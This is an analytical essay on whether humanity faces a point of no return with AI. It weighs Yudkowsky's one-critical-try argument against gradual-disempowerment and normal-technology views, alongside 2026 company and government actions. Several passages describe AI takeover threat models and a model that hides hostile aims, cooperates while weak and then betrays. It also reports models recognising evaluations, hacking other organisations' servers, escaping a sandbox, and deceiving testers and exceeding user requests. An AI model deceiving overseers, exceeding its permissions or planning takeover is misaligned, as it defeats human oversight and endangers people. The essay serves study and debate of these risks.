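The 49.6% covers only employees, so the ten-point gap between the two figures doesn't show that workers have lost ten percentage points. A broad measure of labour's share also tries to include the part of a self-employed plumber's income that she earns by working, which doesn't count as employee compensation. Both figures are shares of nearly the same total, since gross domestic income is in theory equal to GDP.

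A comparison over time is better made with a single series. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates labor share by dividing the pay of workers in a sector, including the self-employed, by the value of that sector's output (FRED, *Business Sector*, 2026). The share was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, a record low (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, 2026). It had held roughly steady between 60% and 65% from the Second World War until early this century (Reuters, *Fed's Barr*, 2026), so it has since fallen by at least seven points.

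The fall is therefore real, but recent AI can't have caused most of it, because the decline began too early. GDN Online attributes the long decline partly to weaker unions and globalisation. International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026) reports that economists disagree about how much of it reflects workers' bargaining power, automation or changes in how businesses record their income. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in November 2026 that there had been "relatively little displacement" of workers by AI so far, though he saw signs that it was replacing some younger and less experienced ones. The economist Gregory Daco thinks that even the recent gains in productivity predate AI, according to *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026).

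If AI started to drive down workers' share of national income, that would be some evidence for Kulveit and colleagues' view. Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) describes the share as an indicator of whether labour or capital has more power, and workers who are easy to replace have little bargaining power. But a falling share wouldn't show that workers were getting poorer. If pay starts at 50% of total income, and total income then grows by 10% while pay grows by 5%, pay's share falls to 47.7% even though workers are earning more.

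A falling labour share also wouldn't show that humans collectively had lost influence, since the owners who receive the profits are people too. Moving money from workers to shareholders changes which people have power, but humans lose control of the money only when AIs decide how to spend it. Kulveit and colleagues therefore suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from labour's and capital's. They would also track how many major corporate decisions AIs make and how much money AIs spend without supervision.

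A steady share would not be very reassuring either. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which AI gradually takes over every task. Wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so people's pay could look healthy until shortly before the economy stopped needing their work.

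## The view that the decisive moment is the first AI able to overpower humanity

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks there will be a decisive moment however gradually AI improves, because at some point there will be enough machine intelligence in the world to kill everyone if it turned against people. From then on, the no-retries premise applies, meaning that people would not get to try again after a failure. Gradual disempowerment, by contrast, could happen without any decisive moment.

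Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The best-known statement of his view is point 3 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster that he published in June 2022. He argues there that alignment must work on the first critical try at running a dangerously intelligent AI. An AI would count as dangerous if it could design microscopic machines, get onto the internet without permission and pay somebody to mix the ingredients for them. It would also count if it could hack enough computers to build something smarter than itself, or manipulate people as easily as people operate machinery. It wouldn't have to run the economy or command an army first, so the decisive moment could come while AI's public role was still fairly small.

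Building such an AI isn't a point of no return in itself, because people can still change their plans if the AI is aligned. But if they are wrong about whether it is aligned, they could lose that ability.

Yudkowsky says he would accept a powerful AI that had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He doesn't think alignment is impossible, and he thinks researchers would find methods that worked within a hundred years if they could go back in time after each catastrophe. But he thinks they will have no retries and much less time. He expects that two years after one developer is able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, so a careful developer who declines to build the dangerous system only delays the problem.

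### Two Mars probes and a line of forts

Yudkowsky (2026) returned to the argument in May, in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence), because he thought many people in AI safety kept misreading it. Most of the essay is about historical failures.

By 1982 the Viking 1 lander had been working on Mars for six years and its battery was wearing out. Nobody could replace it, but the engineers had built the lander to accept new software by radio. In November they sent an update to stop the battery from running down too far. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could receive no further updates. The engineers tried to guess where the antenna was pointing, but they never regained contact.

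NASA could correct many kinds of mistake over the radio link, but not a mistake that broke the link. Similarly, an AI company can retrain a model or switch it off only while those controls still work. AI is probably the harder case, because a misaligned system might disable the controls on purpose.

NASA lost the Mars Observer in 1993, eleven months into its flight and three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, built up in the feed lines over those months and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience from earlier probes, could test equipment in vacuum chambers and knew the relevant physics almost exactly. But no ground test had reproduced eleven months of slow leakage in zero gravity.

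Yudkowsky thinks AI developers are in a worse position, since they understand their systems far less well than NASA understood valves. They also can't test an AI that is able to kill everyone without risking that it will. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the AI that people can safely test as "operating under a different regime" from the one that matters. Relying on such tests is like lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion, which doesn't work because a thief who can think ahead will return the ten dollars.

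Kokotajlo, in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, points out that rockets and cars don't try to work out whether they are being tested. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organisation METR, told Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that AI models are learning to recognise evaluations. Evaluators then have to guess how a model that recognises a test would behave outside it. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that good behaviour in a test may not carry over, although recognising a test is a long way from planning to take over the world.

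His remaining case is the Maginot Line, the forts that France began building along its borders in 1929. French commanders left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they thought a German army would need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through, giving them time to move troops into position. In May 1940 the Germans came through faster than that, and France fell. Although the invasion was continuous, with one battalion crossing the border after another, France couldn't watch the first battalion emerge from the forest, learn how this war differed from the last one and rebuild its defences before the next arrived.

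The historian Bret Devereaux explains in *Collections* (2021) that France built fortresses before both world wars to close off some lines of attack and channel the enemy into others. One of Yudkowsky's readers objected that the Maginot Line did this job, by pushing the fighting into Belgium, and that it was the French field army that lost. This makes the case a better illustration of Yudkowsky's point about speed, because the plan depended on the field army responding in time. However, French war games before the war had suggested that Germany might come through the Ardennes, and France lost partly because the high command disregarded them.

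### Many survivable parts

Yudkowsky imagines a French official in 1929 who denies that France has only one chance. The official says that French and German soldiers will clash many times and that France won't fall when one soldier does, so it will have plenty of tries. Yudkowsky calls this a fallacy of composition. The official treats the war as survivable because most of its parts are. Similarly, the founders of a shoe company can design a dozen bad shoes before a good one, but they lose the company if the money runs out.

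AI developers can likewise catch one model after another misbehaving and repair each of them. Yudkowsky argues that this record doesn't make the project survivable if it ends with a model whose failure would kill everyone. The official in his analogy also hopes that Russia will invade Germany and save France. The equivalent for AI is the hope that if one superintelligence turns on people, others will stop it. Yudkowsky expects that AIs that nobody knew how to align would bargain among themselves and have no reason to include humans. Even if he is wrong, people who rely on such a plan get only one chance for it to work.

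Another reader asked whether every extinction risk has only one try in this sense, since nobody recovers from extinction. If so, the phrase adds nothing. In the most useful answer, a reader distinguished a critical try from a time limit. An asteroid sets a time limit, and people get as many tries at deflecting it as they have time to launch missions. A try is critical if making it is likely to prevent further tries, as when someone launches an AI that can stop anyone from launching another.

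Kokotajlo thinks there will probably be several critical tries, because each generation of AI will help build the next and any of them could go wrong. If each try has a one-third chance of failure and the results are independent, the chance of surviving two is 2/3 × 2/3, or about 44%, and the chance of surviving three is about 30%. The results may well not be independent, since an aligned AI might make its successor safer. Kokotajlo also expects the critical tries to end once AIs find an alignment method that works for all later generations.

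Kokotajlo treats both "first" and "critical" as matters of degree. For example, sending astronauts up in a capsule identical to ten that have already flown safely is hardly a first try, even though the astronauts could die. Realistic tests would make a dangerous try less of a first, and layers of monitoring could make a failure less likely to be fatal. He puts the chance of failure at 80 or 90% if companies race ahead on their current plans, but he blames this more on the race than on the number of tries.

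### Whether people can learn enough beforehand

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) accuses Yudkowsky of conflating two claims. Christiano accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejects the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from earlier failures. Researchers can build small models of alignment failures and develop tools for seeing what goes on inside an AI, and he expects them to get a lot of feedback about what works.

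Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he never made the second claim. Point 3 of his list says people can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems. One defender compared Christiano's objection to a conversation about rent. Alice asks whether she and Bob will sell enough paintings to pay it this month, and Bob replies that she is neglecting the importance of selling paintings, though she already knows that sales help.

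That is a fair reading of point 3, but other parts of the list are much more negative. In point 13, Yudkowsky argues that many of the problems of superintelligence won't appear in weaker systems. One such problem is an AI deliberately acting more aligned than it is, and he guesses that about half of the problems will first appear after that one. To prepare for them, researchers would have to predict every dangerous problem, produce it early in the laboratory and find a solution that still worked on the real problem. Christiano's summary slightly exaggerates this position.

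Christiano thinks point 13 is misleading because researchers can study deceptive AIs in advance. If they fail to solve deception, everyone dies whether or not other problems remain. If they succeed, they can study those other problems in AIs that no longer hide them. He therefore doubts that the order in which problems appear affects the overall chance of success much. His argument holds only if researchers can tell that they have solved deception, and an AI that was good enough at deceiving them would appear honest.

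Sam Marks, an alignment researcher whom Yudkowsky's defenders had also accused of misreading him, repeated in the discussion that he thinks each level of AI capability carries some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and that work with weaker AIs can reduce that chance substantially. In his view, the size of the reduction depends on how much time people have with the weaker AIs, how well they use that time and how closely those AIs resemble the stronger ones. Marks calls this a quantitative disagreement and says Yudkowsky's essay didn't change his mind about it.

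The Mars Observer shows that a great deal of knowledge can still be too little, but it doesn't show how much would be enough for AI. Yudkowsky thinks it would be absurd to claim that the step to superintelligence is smaller than the step from a NASA test chamber to space. He may well be right, but a large difference between testing and real use matters only if it affects whatever keeps the system safe, and that has to be argued separately for each alignment method.

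In the discussion, Jackson Wagner, a former aerospace engineer, cited failure rates for small, cheap satellites. Until about 2009, roughly half of them never made contact after launch or stopped transmitting within days. The failure rate later fell to around 20%. Wagner attributes most of the improvement to companies that launched many copies of one design and to universities that bought parts that had already flown. Experience with one satellite carried over well when the next one closely resembled it.

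*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* makes a similar argument about AI. The techniques that aligned GPT-3, a model from 2020, don't need to work on GPT-5.4. Developers only have to get from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and from there to the next model. A defender of Yudkowsky replied that this holds only until a model can work against the safeguards. Improving the safeguards between models is like building a higher wall each time a thief gets cleverer, which keeps him out for a while but doesn't stop him from wanting to get in.

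Jakub Kraus (2025) makes a related criticism of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. He says they don't make clear why they expect such a clean break between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first that could kill everyone. He thinks aligning AI step by step could keep working if there is no sudden jump in capability.

A sharp change in behaviour doesn't require a sharp change in capability, though. Suppose an AI has aims that conflict with people's, and its chance of winning a conflict rises slowly from 1% to 90% over several models. If it reasons well, it will cooperate while the odds are bad and may stop when they become good. Developers would see steady improvement followed by an abrupt betrayal. This assumes that the AI already has such aims, that it hides them successfully and that no earlier model misjudges the odds and gives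 itself away. Kraus is right that Yudkowsky and Soares haven't shown all this, but their argument doesn't depend on a jump in capability.

### Why one side wins every war

In the Maginot Line example, Germany also had a single try. It had one chance to get through the Ardennes before the French could respond, and it succeeded. One of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out that both sides in a war are in this position and one of them often wins, so having a single try can't by itself make failure likely. The reader agrees with Yudkowsky that alignment is very hard, but thinks this is for other reasons, such as the gap between safe tests and the real event.

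An AI that wanted to take over might also have only one try. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 nearly loses everything when researchers catch it. Yudkowsky's supporters answer that a superintelligence would be so much cleverer than people that its one try would be like a game of chess against a baby. That could be true of a mature superintelligence, but the first AI to attempt a takeover may be only somewhat better than people at planning, and it would have no experience of how governments react.

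However, people have to survive every takeover attempt, whereas an AI whose plan failed unnoticed could try another, and later AIs could learn from the attempts that people did notice. One reader worried that companies would treat the early failures as ordinary security breaches and fix the security but not the alignment problem, so that future AIs would learn more from the failures than people did.

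### When correction is slower than events

Another reader suggested dropping the phrase "one try" and comparing how fast a system goes off course with how fast its controllers can bring it back. Viking's controllers lost their only means of correction, while the Mars Observer's controllers didn't know anything was wrong. The French misjudged both speeds, expecting the Germans to be slower and their own troops to be quicker.

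Gradual progress might not weaken the no-retries premise if models are released faster than their faults can be repaired. Suppose a company releases a stronger model every four months, and needs a year to discover a fault, agree on the cause and confirm that a repair works. By then it has released three more models. If the second of them was able to overpower humanity, the repair came too late, even though no model was much stronger than the one before. With a year between models, the company could have applied the repair in time. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't rule out this slower pace, and one reader asked him whether AI might develop slowly enough for a worldwide ban on training frontier models to work partway through.

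Discovering that an AI system is dangerous may not be enough to make a company stop. Kokotajlo puts much of his remaining hope in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, because it could reveal a dangerous system before it acts. He was told in reply that the company would carry on anyway, for fear that a competitor would catch up. He has seen something like this in war games at the AI Futures Project. In several, the AIs told the chief executive that they couldn't reliably align the next generation, and the executive told them to do their best in the time available.

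Christiano accepts more of this view than his reputation as Yudkowsky's main critic might suggest. In 2022 he expected AI to go from having a large impact to transforming the world beyond recognition within years, possibly months. He also thought companies could build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failures wouldn't force them to solve it until it was too late. In his view, this makes the problem much harder for institutions, though not for science. He has since become less confident that progress will be gradual. According to a comment on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, he now thinks there is only a 40% chance that world output will double over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

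## The view that society can still correct course, and the record so far

People who lose influence over AI might win it back. Kokotajlo and Kulveit both worry that too few people will object while objecting still works. Some critics think this misjudges how people behave when a technology threatens them. They expect people to fight over AI while they still can, and don't think anyone can know in advance who will win.

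### Conflict and backlash

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that every feedback loop in two accounts of gradual catastrophe makes the danger worse. One account, *Gradual Disempowerment*, makes six claims about how institutions could stop serving people. In the other, Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes how smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, could build up until society collapses.

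Suppose banks replace half of their staff with AI. Their profits grow, they spend some of the money on lobbying, and the government makes it easier to replace the rest. This is positive feedback, because the change has effects that push it further. But the people who lost their jobs might also organise, and a party might win their votes by promising limits on AI. That is negative feedback, which counteracts the change. Both can happen at once, and the outcome depends on which is stronger, so an account that includes only positive feedback will always conclude that the change continues.

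The strength of the backlash depends partly on what people believe. If enough customers think their bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. Jedlička thinks that, in the same way, whether the public blames AI for a round of layoffs matters more than whether AI caused them.

Jedlička also points to a long history of organised resistance. English textile workers known as the Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and rioters attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. He notes that many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled and may be better at organising than earlier generations. But he concedes that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect. Someone who fears a point of no return can therefore expect riots and still think they will fail.

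Jedlička is a little unfair when he says these accounts reduce people to onlookers. Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, foresees widespread protest but doubts that it would succeed. Jedlička accepts that a government could suppress an uprising and come out stronger, perhaps permanently. He leaves the question of when resistance would succeed to later research.

Jedlička also uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden change in society that people bring about because they expect a breakthrough in AI, whether or not the breakthrough ever comes. Forecasts of an unstoppable AI could prove wrong by frightening governments into stopping it. In 2020 Kokotajlo feared that people would lose their influence before AI became very capable, but Jedlička argues that they might also use it before then.

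Jedlička expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, so people could lose influence in one of them without losing it in the others. This is a fair objection to any account in which the whole world declines together. However, Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition puts slow-moving countries at a disadvantage, and Jedlička doesn't explain how a cautious region would withstand that pressure. His paper makes a smooth, quiet decline look less likely, but it is much weaker evidence that people would keep their influence, because they could also lose it in open conflict.

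### Slow adoption

A backlash takes time to organise, and Narayanan gives a reason in *AI as Normal Technology* to think there will be time. He divides a technology's progress into invention, innovation and diffusion. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, and people and organisations gradually learn to use them. Narayanan sees a big gap between models and products, because a model's test results don't show whether a product built on it will be useful.

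The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan developed the argument with Sayash Kapoor in 2025. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They think the deployment lag, the time between an AI capability existing and its having a given effect on the world, depends largely on how fast organisations can change. Electricity, for example, did little for productivity until factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines, nearly forty years after Edison's first power station.

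Narayanan and Kapoor think the lag is longest where mistakes are dangerous. They describe a program for detecting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting diagnoses doctors had already made. Failures like this make hospitals cautious and give regulators a reason to demand better evidence. Institutions can also add restrictions after an accident. Automated trading probably contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, and new limits on trading followed.

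Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to make decisions about AI one industry at a time, with the chance to learn from each before the next. They therefore think people can stay in control without drastic new policies or technical breakthroughs. They call this their median expectation, not a certainty.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that gradual effects would not be enough to show that AI is like earlier technologies. The effects may be gradual only at first. People could spend ten years learning to use AI, and the economy could then change very fast once AIs were doing the learning.

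Deployment lag also gives no protection from a system that does damage before anyone deploys it. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its models had hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. One of the models was newly released, but another, which OpenAI called "even more capable", was still in internal testing, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). Days later Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during tests. Some observers noted that people had disabled some of the safeguards, so these incidents don't show that AIs can defeat a company's full defences. Even so, the harm came from developing AI, which counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the risks come mainly from deploying it.

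### Why the people in charge would let it happen

Even if AI spreads quickly, society would lose the ability to change course only if presidents and company directors went along with their own loss of power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that they probably wouldn't, as long as engineers had solved alignment.

The argument begins with the claim that humans would still hold the wealth if AIs did all the work. If AIs received no wages, all income would go to the owners of capital, who are people. If AIs did receive wages, competition between them might push those wages down to the cost of the computing power they run on, and governments could tax anything above that. Owners wouldn't need to understand the new economy, because AIs could invest for them. Most people own little capital, so this would make the world extremely unequal.

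The post's author thinks only dozens of people would have to cooperate to keep control, namely those in charge of the few countries and companies that lead in AI. If alignment works, each of them could have an honest and very capable AI adviser to warn them if they were about to lose everything. They would also meet repeatedly, which the author thinks makes agreement much easier than in a single encounter.

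The earlier example of two rival states shows why. Each state scored 3 if both switched off their AIs and 1 if both carried on, while a state that carried on alone scored 4 and its rival 0. If they play once, both carry on. Suppose instead that they play every year, and each counts a point next year as worth w points this year, with w between 0 and 1. Each threatens to carry on forever if the other ever does. A state that keeps its AIs off gets 3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3/(1 − w). A state that cheats gets 4 in the first year and 1 in every later year, for a total of 4 + w/(1 − w). Keeping the agreement scores at least as high whenever w is one-third or more, so the two states don't need to be especially patient.

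But the threat works only if the victim can still carry it out. If a state gained a decisive strategic advantage from one year of cheating, it might score 4 in every later year too, and then it would not keep the agreement, however patient it was. Repetition therefore helps more with the slow losses that Kulveit describes than with the sudden ones that Yudkowsky expects.

The author uses a similar contrast to argue that work on gradual disempowerment can wait. By the time an AI takeover is apparent, it may be too late to respond, and a powerful opponent will be resisting. Gradual disempowerment would let people study the problem as it developed, with help from AI, and respond more effectively than they could today.

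Kulveit replied that formal power may not remain real power. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, acts in the King's name, but he has very little say in what it collects. Another reader answered that British kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II was deposed. Later kings gave up their remaining power more peacefully, after seeing Louis XVI executed in France. This history supports Jedlička's expectation of conflict, but it's hardly reassuring, because the kings who fought back still lost.

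A further reply is that people living on investments or state payments would depend on the state to protect their property much more than workers do. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a wage, but somebody whose work nobody wants can't recover that way.

The author also tried to make the best case for the other side and found it stronger than expected. In that scenario, hundreds of firms sell AIs that flatter their users, and people come to dislike the ones that give unwelcome warnings. Governments can't check whether a rival's AI will keep a promise without inspecting its code and training data, which the rival refuses to reveal. The author still guesses that if alignment is solved, all humans losing power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

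For most people, extreme concentration of power would also be a point of no return. If only a few hundred people could still redirect AI, humanity would have kept some influence, but nearly everyone would have lost theirs. The post gives good reasons to doubt that presidents and chief executives will gradually become powerless, but much weaker reasons to doubt that voters will.

### Why resistance might weaken

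The obvious reply to all three critics is that resistance gets harder as people depend more on AI. Jedlička partly makes this point himself. He imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" that would grow as AI spread and would have the money and political power to defend it. The bloc would be made up of AI companies, their workers, their suppliers and others whose income depends on the technology.

A crude calculation shows how pressure to change course could rise and then fall as AI replaces workers. Suppose that workers object to AI only after it replaces them, and that their power to force a change depends on how many workers the economy still needs. The pressure is then the percentage who have lost their jobs multiplied by the percentage who haven't. When AI has replaced 10% of workers, the pressure is 10 × 90 = 900. It peaks at 2,500 when AI has replaced 50%, and at 90% it is back to 900, although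 nine times as many people object as at 10%.

Jedlička would be right about the first half of this process and Kulveit about the second. The outcome depends on whether the pressure peaks high enough to change policy, and whether people win something durable while it lasts, such as a law that is hard to repeal. The numbers omit many factors. Unemployed people can still vote, and people may object to AI before it affects them, which is Jedlička's point about anticipation. Both would make the pressure last longer, while restrictions on protest would make it fade sooner.

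The best time to act may be well before the damage peaks. The events of 2026 are useful evidence because AI has not yet replaced most workers, and people should still have most of the influence they will ever have. These events show something about both people's ability to stop or redirect AI and their willingness to do so. A government that could close a data centre but doesn't want to hasn't lost its influence. But unwillingness is reassuring only if it might change, and in one of Kokotajlo's 2020 examples it never does, because propaganda has made agreement impossible.

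### What AI companies did in 2026

OpenAI's decisions are the clearest evidence that a company can still stop. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August, after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, an isolated space for testing, OpenAI paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* includes among its reasons for concern the Hugging Face hack and preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities. OpenAI said it would secure its research environments better and do more to monitor its models' written reasoning.

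Commercial pressure continued, though. By 11 September OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra, and demand was so high that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

Then, on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), the company had planned an October debut in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that it showed what the company considered high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked for without checking back. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays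 latest model over security concerns*, adds that it had become more persistent at completing tasks, which is useful only when someone has authorised what it is doing.

This is strong evidence of the capacity to change course. OpenAI's tests revealed a problem, its researchers raised it, and managers gave up a product they had already scheduled. It also shows willingness, at least when changing course means delaying a release. But OpenAI stopped a single model that customers did not yet rely on. Withdrawing a system that hospitals or armed forces already used would be much harder. The tests also worked because the deception was detectable, and Yudkowsky doubts it will be in the model that matters most.

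One company's restraint also does little if its rivals carry on. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed a voluntary pause that rival laboratories would join, though Siddiqui reports that agreement may be difficult. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, warned that swarms of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. Both men and other industry leaders called for slower development that month, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

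These statements count against the idea that AI leaders can't recognise the danger until it is too late. They also followed real accidents, as people who hope warning shots will prompt action would expect. But a chief executive who calls for everyone to slow down may be saying that he won't do it alone. If so, the industry could slow down and lacks only an agreement, as in the two-state game before anyone makes a credible threat.

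### What governments and voters did in 2026

Governments could supply that threat, and the American government has shown that it can affect a release. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the Trump administration asked OpenAI in June to stagger the launch of GPT-5.6 and to let officials approve access customer by customer. The government was willing to intervene over security, but it made a request, so it is unclear what would happen if a company refused.

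The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, can still use existing law to force powerful companies to reveal information. CBS News reported in October that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, among other things. According to Axios, the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to changes in how it designs its models. However, the law covers unfair and deceptive business practices, and an investigation isn't an order to stop anything. The inquiry is better evidence that officials can find out what companies are doing than that they are willing to redirect it.

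The Digital Omnibus, which amended the EU's AI Act, provides evidence for both sides. It banned "nudification" apps, which produce fake naked pictures of real people, and the European Commission announced in December that the ban had begun to apply. The ban shows that the EU can still outlaw a use of AI across 27 countries. But it was an easy test of the EU's willingness to act, because the harm is obvious and no large industry depends on these apps.

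The same law postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July. These include some systems that companies use to choose whom to hire, so the rules affect many more businesses than the ban does. The EU chose to delay duties it was still able to impose, and it could in principle bring the dates forward again. The danger is that by 2027 more employers will have built their work around such systems and will have more reason to ask for another delay.

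Public support for slowing AI is ahead of policy. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly. Majorities of both parties said it was too fast, which is rare in a country as divided as the United States. The poll is evidence of willingness in a weak sense, because respondents give up nothing by saying that AI should slow down. It isn't evidence of capacity, since people with this opinion still need a party, a union or a campaign to turn it into law. But it does count against one of Kokotajlo's fears, that public debate would become too tribal for people to recognise the problem together.

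Changing course is also becoming more expensive. The Next Web reported in October that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, by Bloomberg's count. The total includes data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some items unrelated to AI. These commitments give lenders, landlords and power companies a reason to oppose restrictions on AI, but they don't take away any government's power to impose them, and a data centre can run safer systems as easily as dangerous ones. These groups are the closest match in the 2026 record to Jedlička's loyalist bloc, and they affect society's willingness to change course before they affect its capacity to do so.

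An agreement between the United States and China would do most to relieve the competitive pressure, and together the two governments could restrain most of the world's leading AI companies. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, the journalist Catherine Thorbecke wrote in December. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. Without a written agreement, neither government can accuse the other of breaking a promise, so the talks have not yet changed what either can safely do.

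### What would change the balance

None of these actions forced an unwilling company to accept a large and lasting loss. The view that society can correct course would be much better supported if one did. For example, a government might order a company to withdraw a profitable system used by millions of people, and keep enforcing the order while foreign rivals continued to sell theirs. A treaty that let inspectors into data centres would be even stronger evidence, because it would show that competing states can restrain each other.

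The view would be weakened if people tried hard to change course and failed. Suppose a serious accident led a large majority to demand limits, a legislature passed them, and officials then found that they couldn't switch off the systems without shutting down hospitals or tax collection. That would be evidence that society had lost the ability to change course. If accidents kept getting worse and each drew a weaker response, that would suggest people were permanently losing the willingness to act, although a single weak response could have many causes.

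According to a comment on *is ai as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. OpenAI has described Astra as state-of-the-art at computer use, browsing and professional work, which sounds much like that assistant. An assistant that worked that soon would weaken his case that institutions have decades to adapt, but it wouldn't show that they can't adapt faster.

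An earlier sign may come from Europe. If the high-risk rules take effect in December 2027, after businesses have spent another year or more coming to rely on AI, the EU will have imposed a burden that many of them would rather avoid. If it postpones the rules again because employers can no longer manage without the systems, that would be an early case of the dependence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A delay because regulators haven't finished writing the technical standards would be little evidence either way.

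## Whether a point of no return can be dated

Even a clear sign of dependence on AI, such as a second European delay, wouldn't show how long people had left to change course. In his career advice, Kokotajlo assumes this time has an end date that people can plan around. Zack M. Davis, a writer on the forum where Kokotajlo published his post, disputed this in comments on *The date of AI Takeover* in about January 2022. Davis agrees that people have to act before an outcome to prevent it. But he thinks "the point of no return" describes a person's plans rather than an event in the world, so it has no date until that person says what they can do.

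### The ball and the net

Davis's example is a 1 kg ball falling under gravity. Nobody can work out when it becomes too late to stop the ball from hitting the ground without knowing what people have to stop it with. Suppose they have a net that breaks if the ball's momentum, its mass times its speed, exceeds X kg·m/s. A ball that starts from rest gains 9.8 m/s of speed each second, so its momentum after t seconds is 9.8t. The last moment to catch it is therefore

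t = X/9.8 seconds.

If X, the most momentum the net can hold, is 19.6, people have 2 seconds to catch the ball, and if it is 49, they have 5 seconds. A ball dropped from 200 metres lands after about 6.4 seconds, ignoring air resistance, with a momentum of about 63. Someone whose net can hold more than that can wait until just before the ball lands, so their point of no return is the impact.

Davis adds that it would be odd to use the point of no return to decide how strong a net to buy, because the date depends on the net. This is awkward for Kokotajlo, who wanted people to use the date to choose a career, because the date depends on the career too. A government official who can negotiate a treaty might still be able to prevent a takeover when a technical researcher no longer could.

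People can also postpone the point of no return by developing better ways to intervene. The chip inspections that Kokotajlo recommends, for example, might let governments stop a project that was already well advanced.

Climate scientists have calculated deadlines of this kind. The European Geosciences Union's *Deadline for climate action* (2018) describes a study by Matthias Aengenheyster and colleagues, who looked for the last year governments could start cutting emissions and still probably keep global warming below 2°C in 2100. *The point of no return*, also from the Union, defines the deadline for each policy as the time when the policy's probability of success drops below a chosen threshold, normally 67%. If governments could raise renewable energy's share by 2% a year, they had to start before 2035. At 5% a year they had another ten years, and removing carbon dioxide from the air on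 a large scale would add six to ten years more. For a limit of 1.5°C, the deadline was 2027 at the faster rate and had already passed at the slower one.

A point of no return can be dated once somebody specifies the target, the action and the threshold, and Davis's objection doesn't rule that out. But Aengenheyster and colleagues had models of how temperature responds to emissions, whereas nobody has a comparable model of how much a treaty or a safety technique would reduce the risk of an AI takeover.

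### Influence that people have already lost

Davis also argues that someone who is pessimistic about alignment should think most of the loss of influence has already happened. Davis says people lost some when OpenAI launched, some in 1960 when the mathematician Norbert Wiener didn't drop his other work to focus on alignment, and some when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection. Another reader suggested that if alignment is impossible, the point of no return was 1837, when Charles Babbage should have kept his design for a mechanical computer secret.

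These examples are partly jokes, but it's hard to say why they are wrong. If influence declines gradually over centuries, no event stands out as the moment when everything went wrong. Davis says a clearly identifiable point of no return would be surprising and would need explaining.

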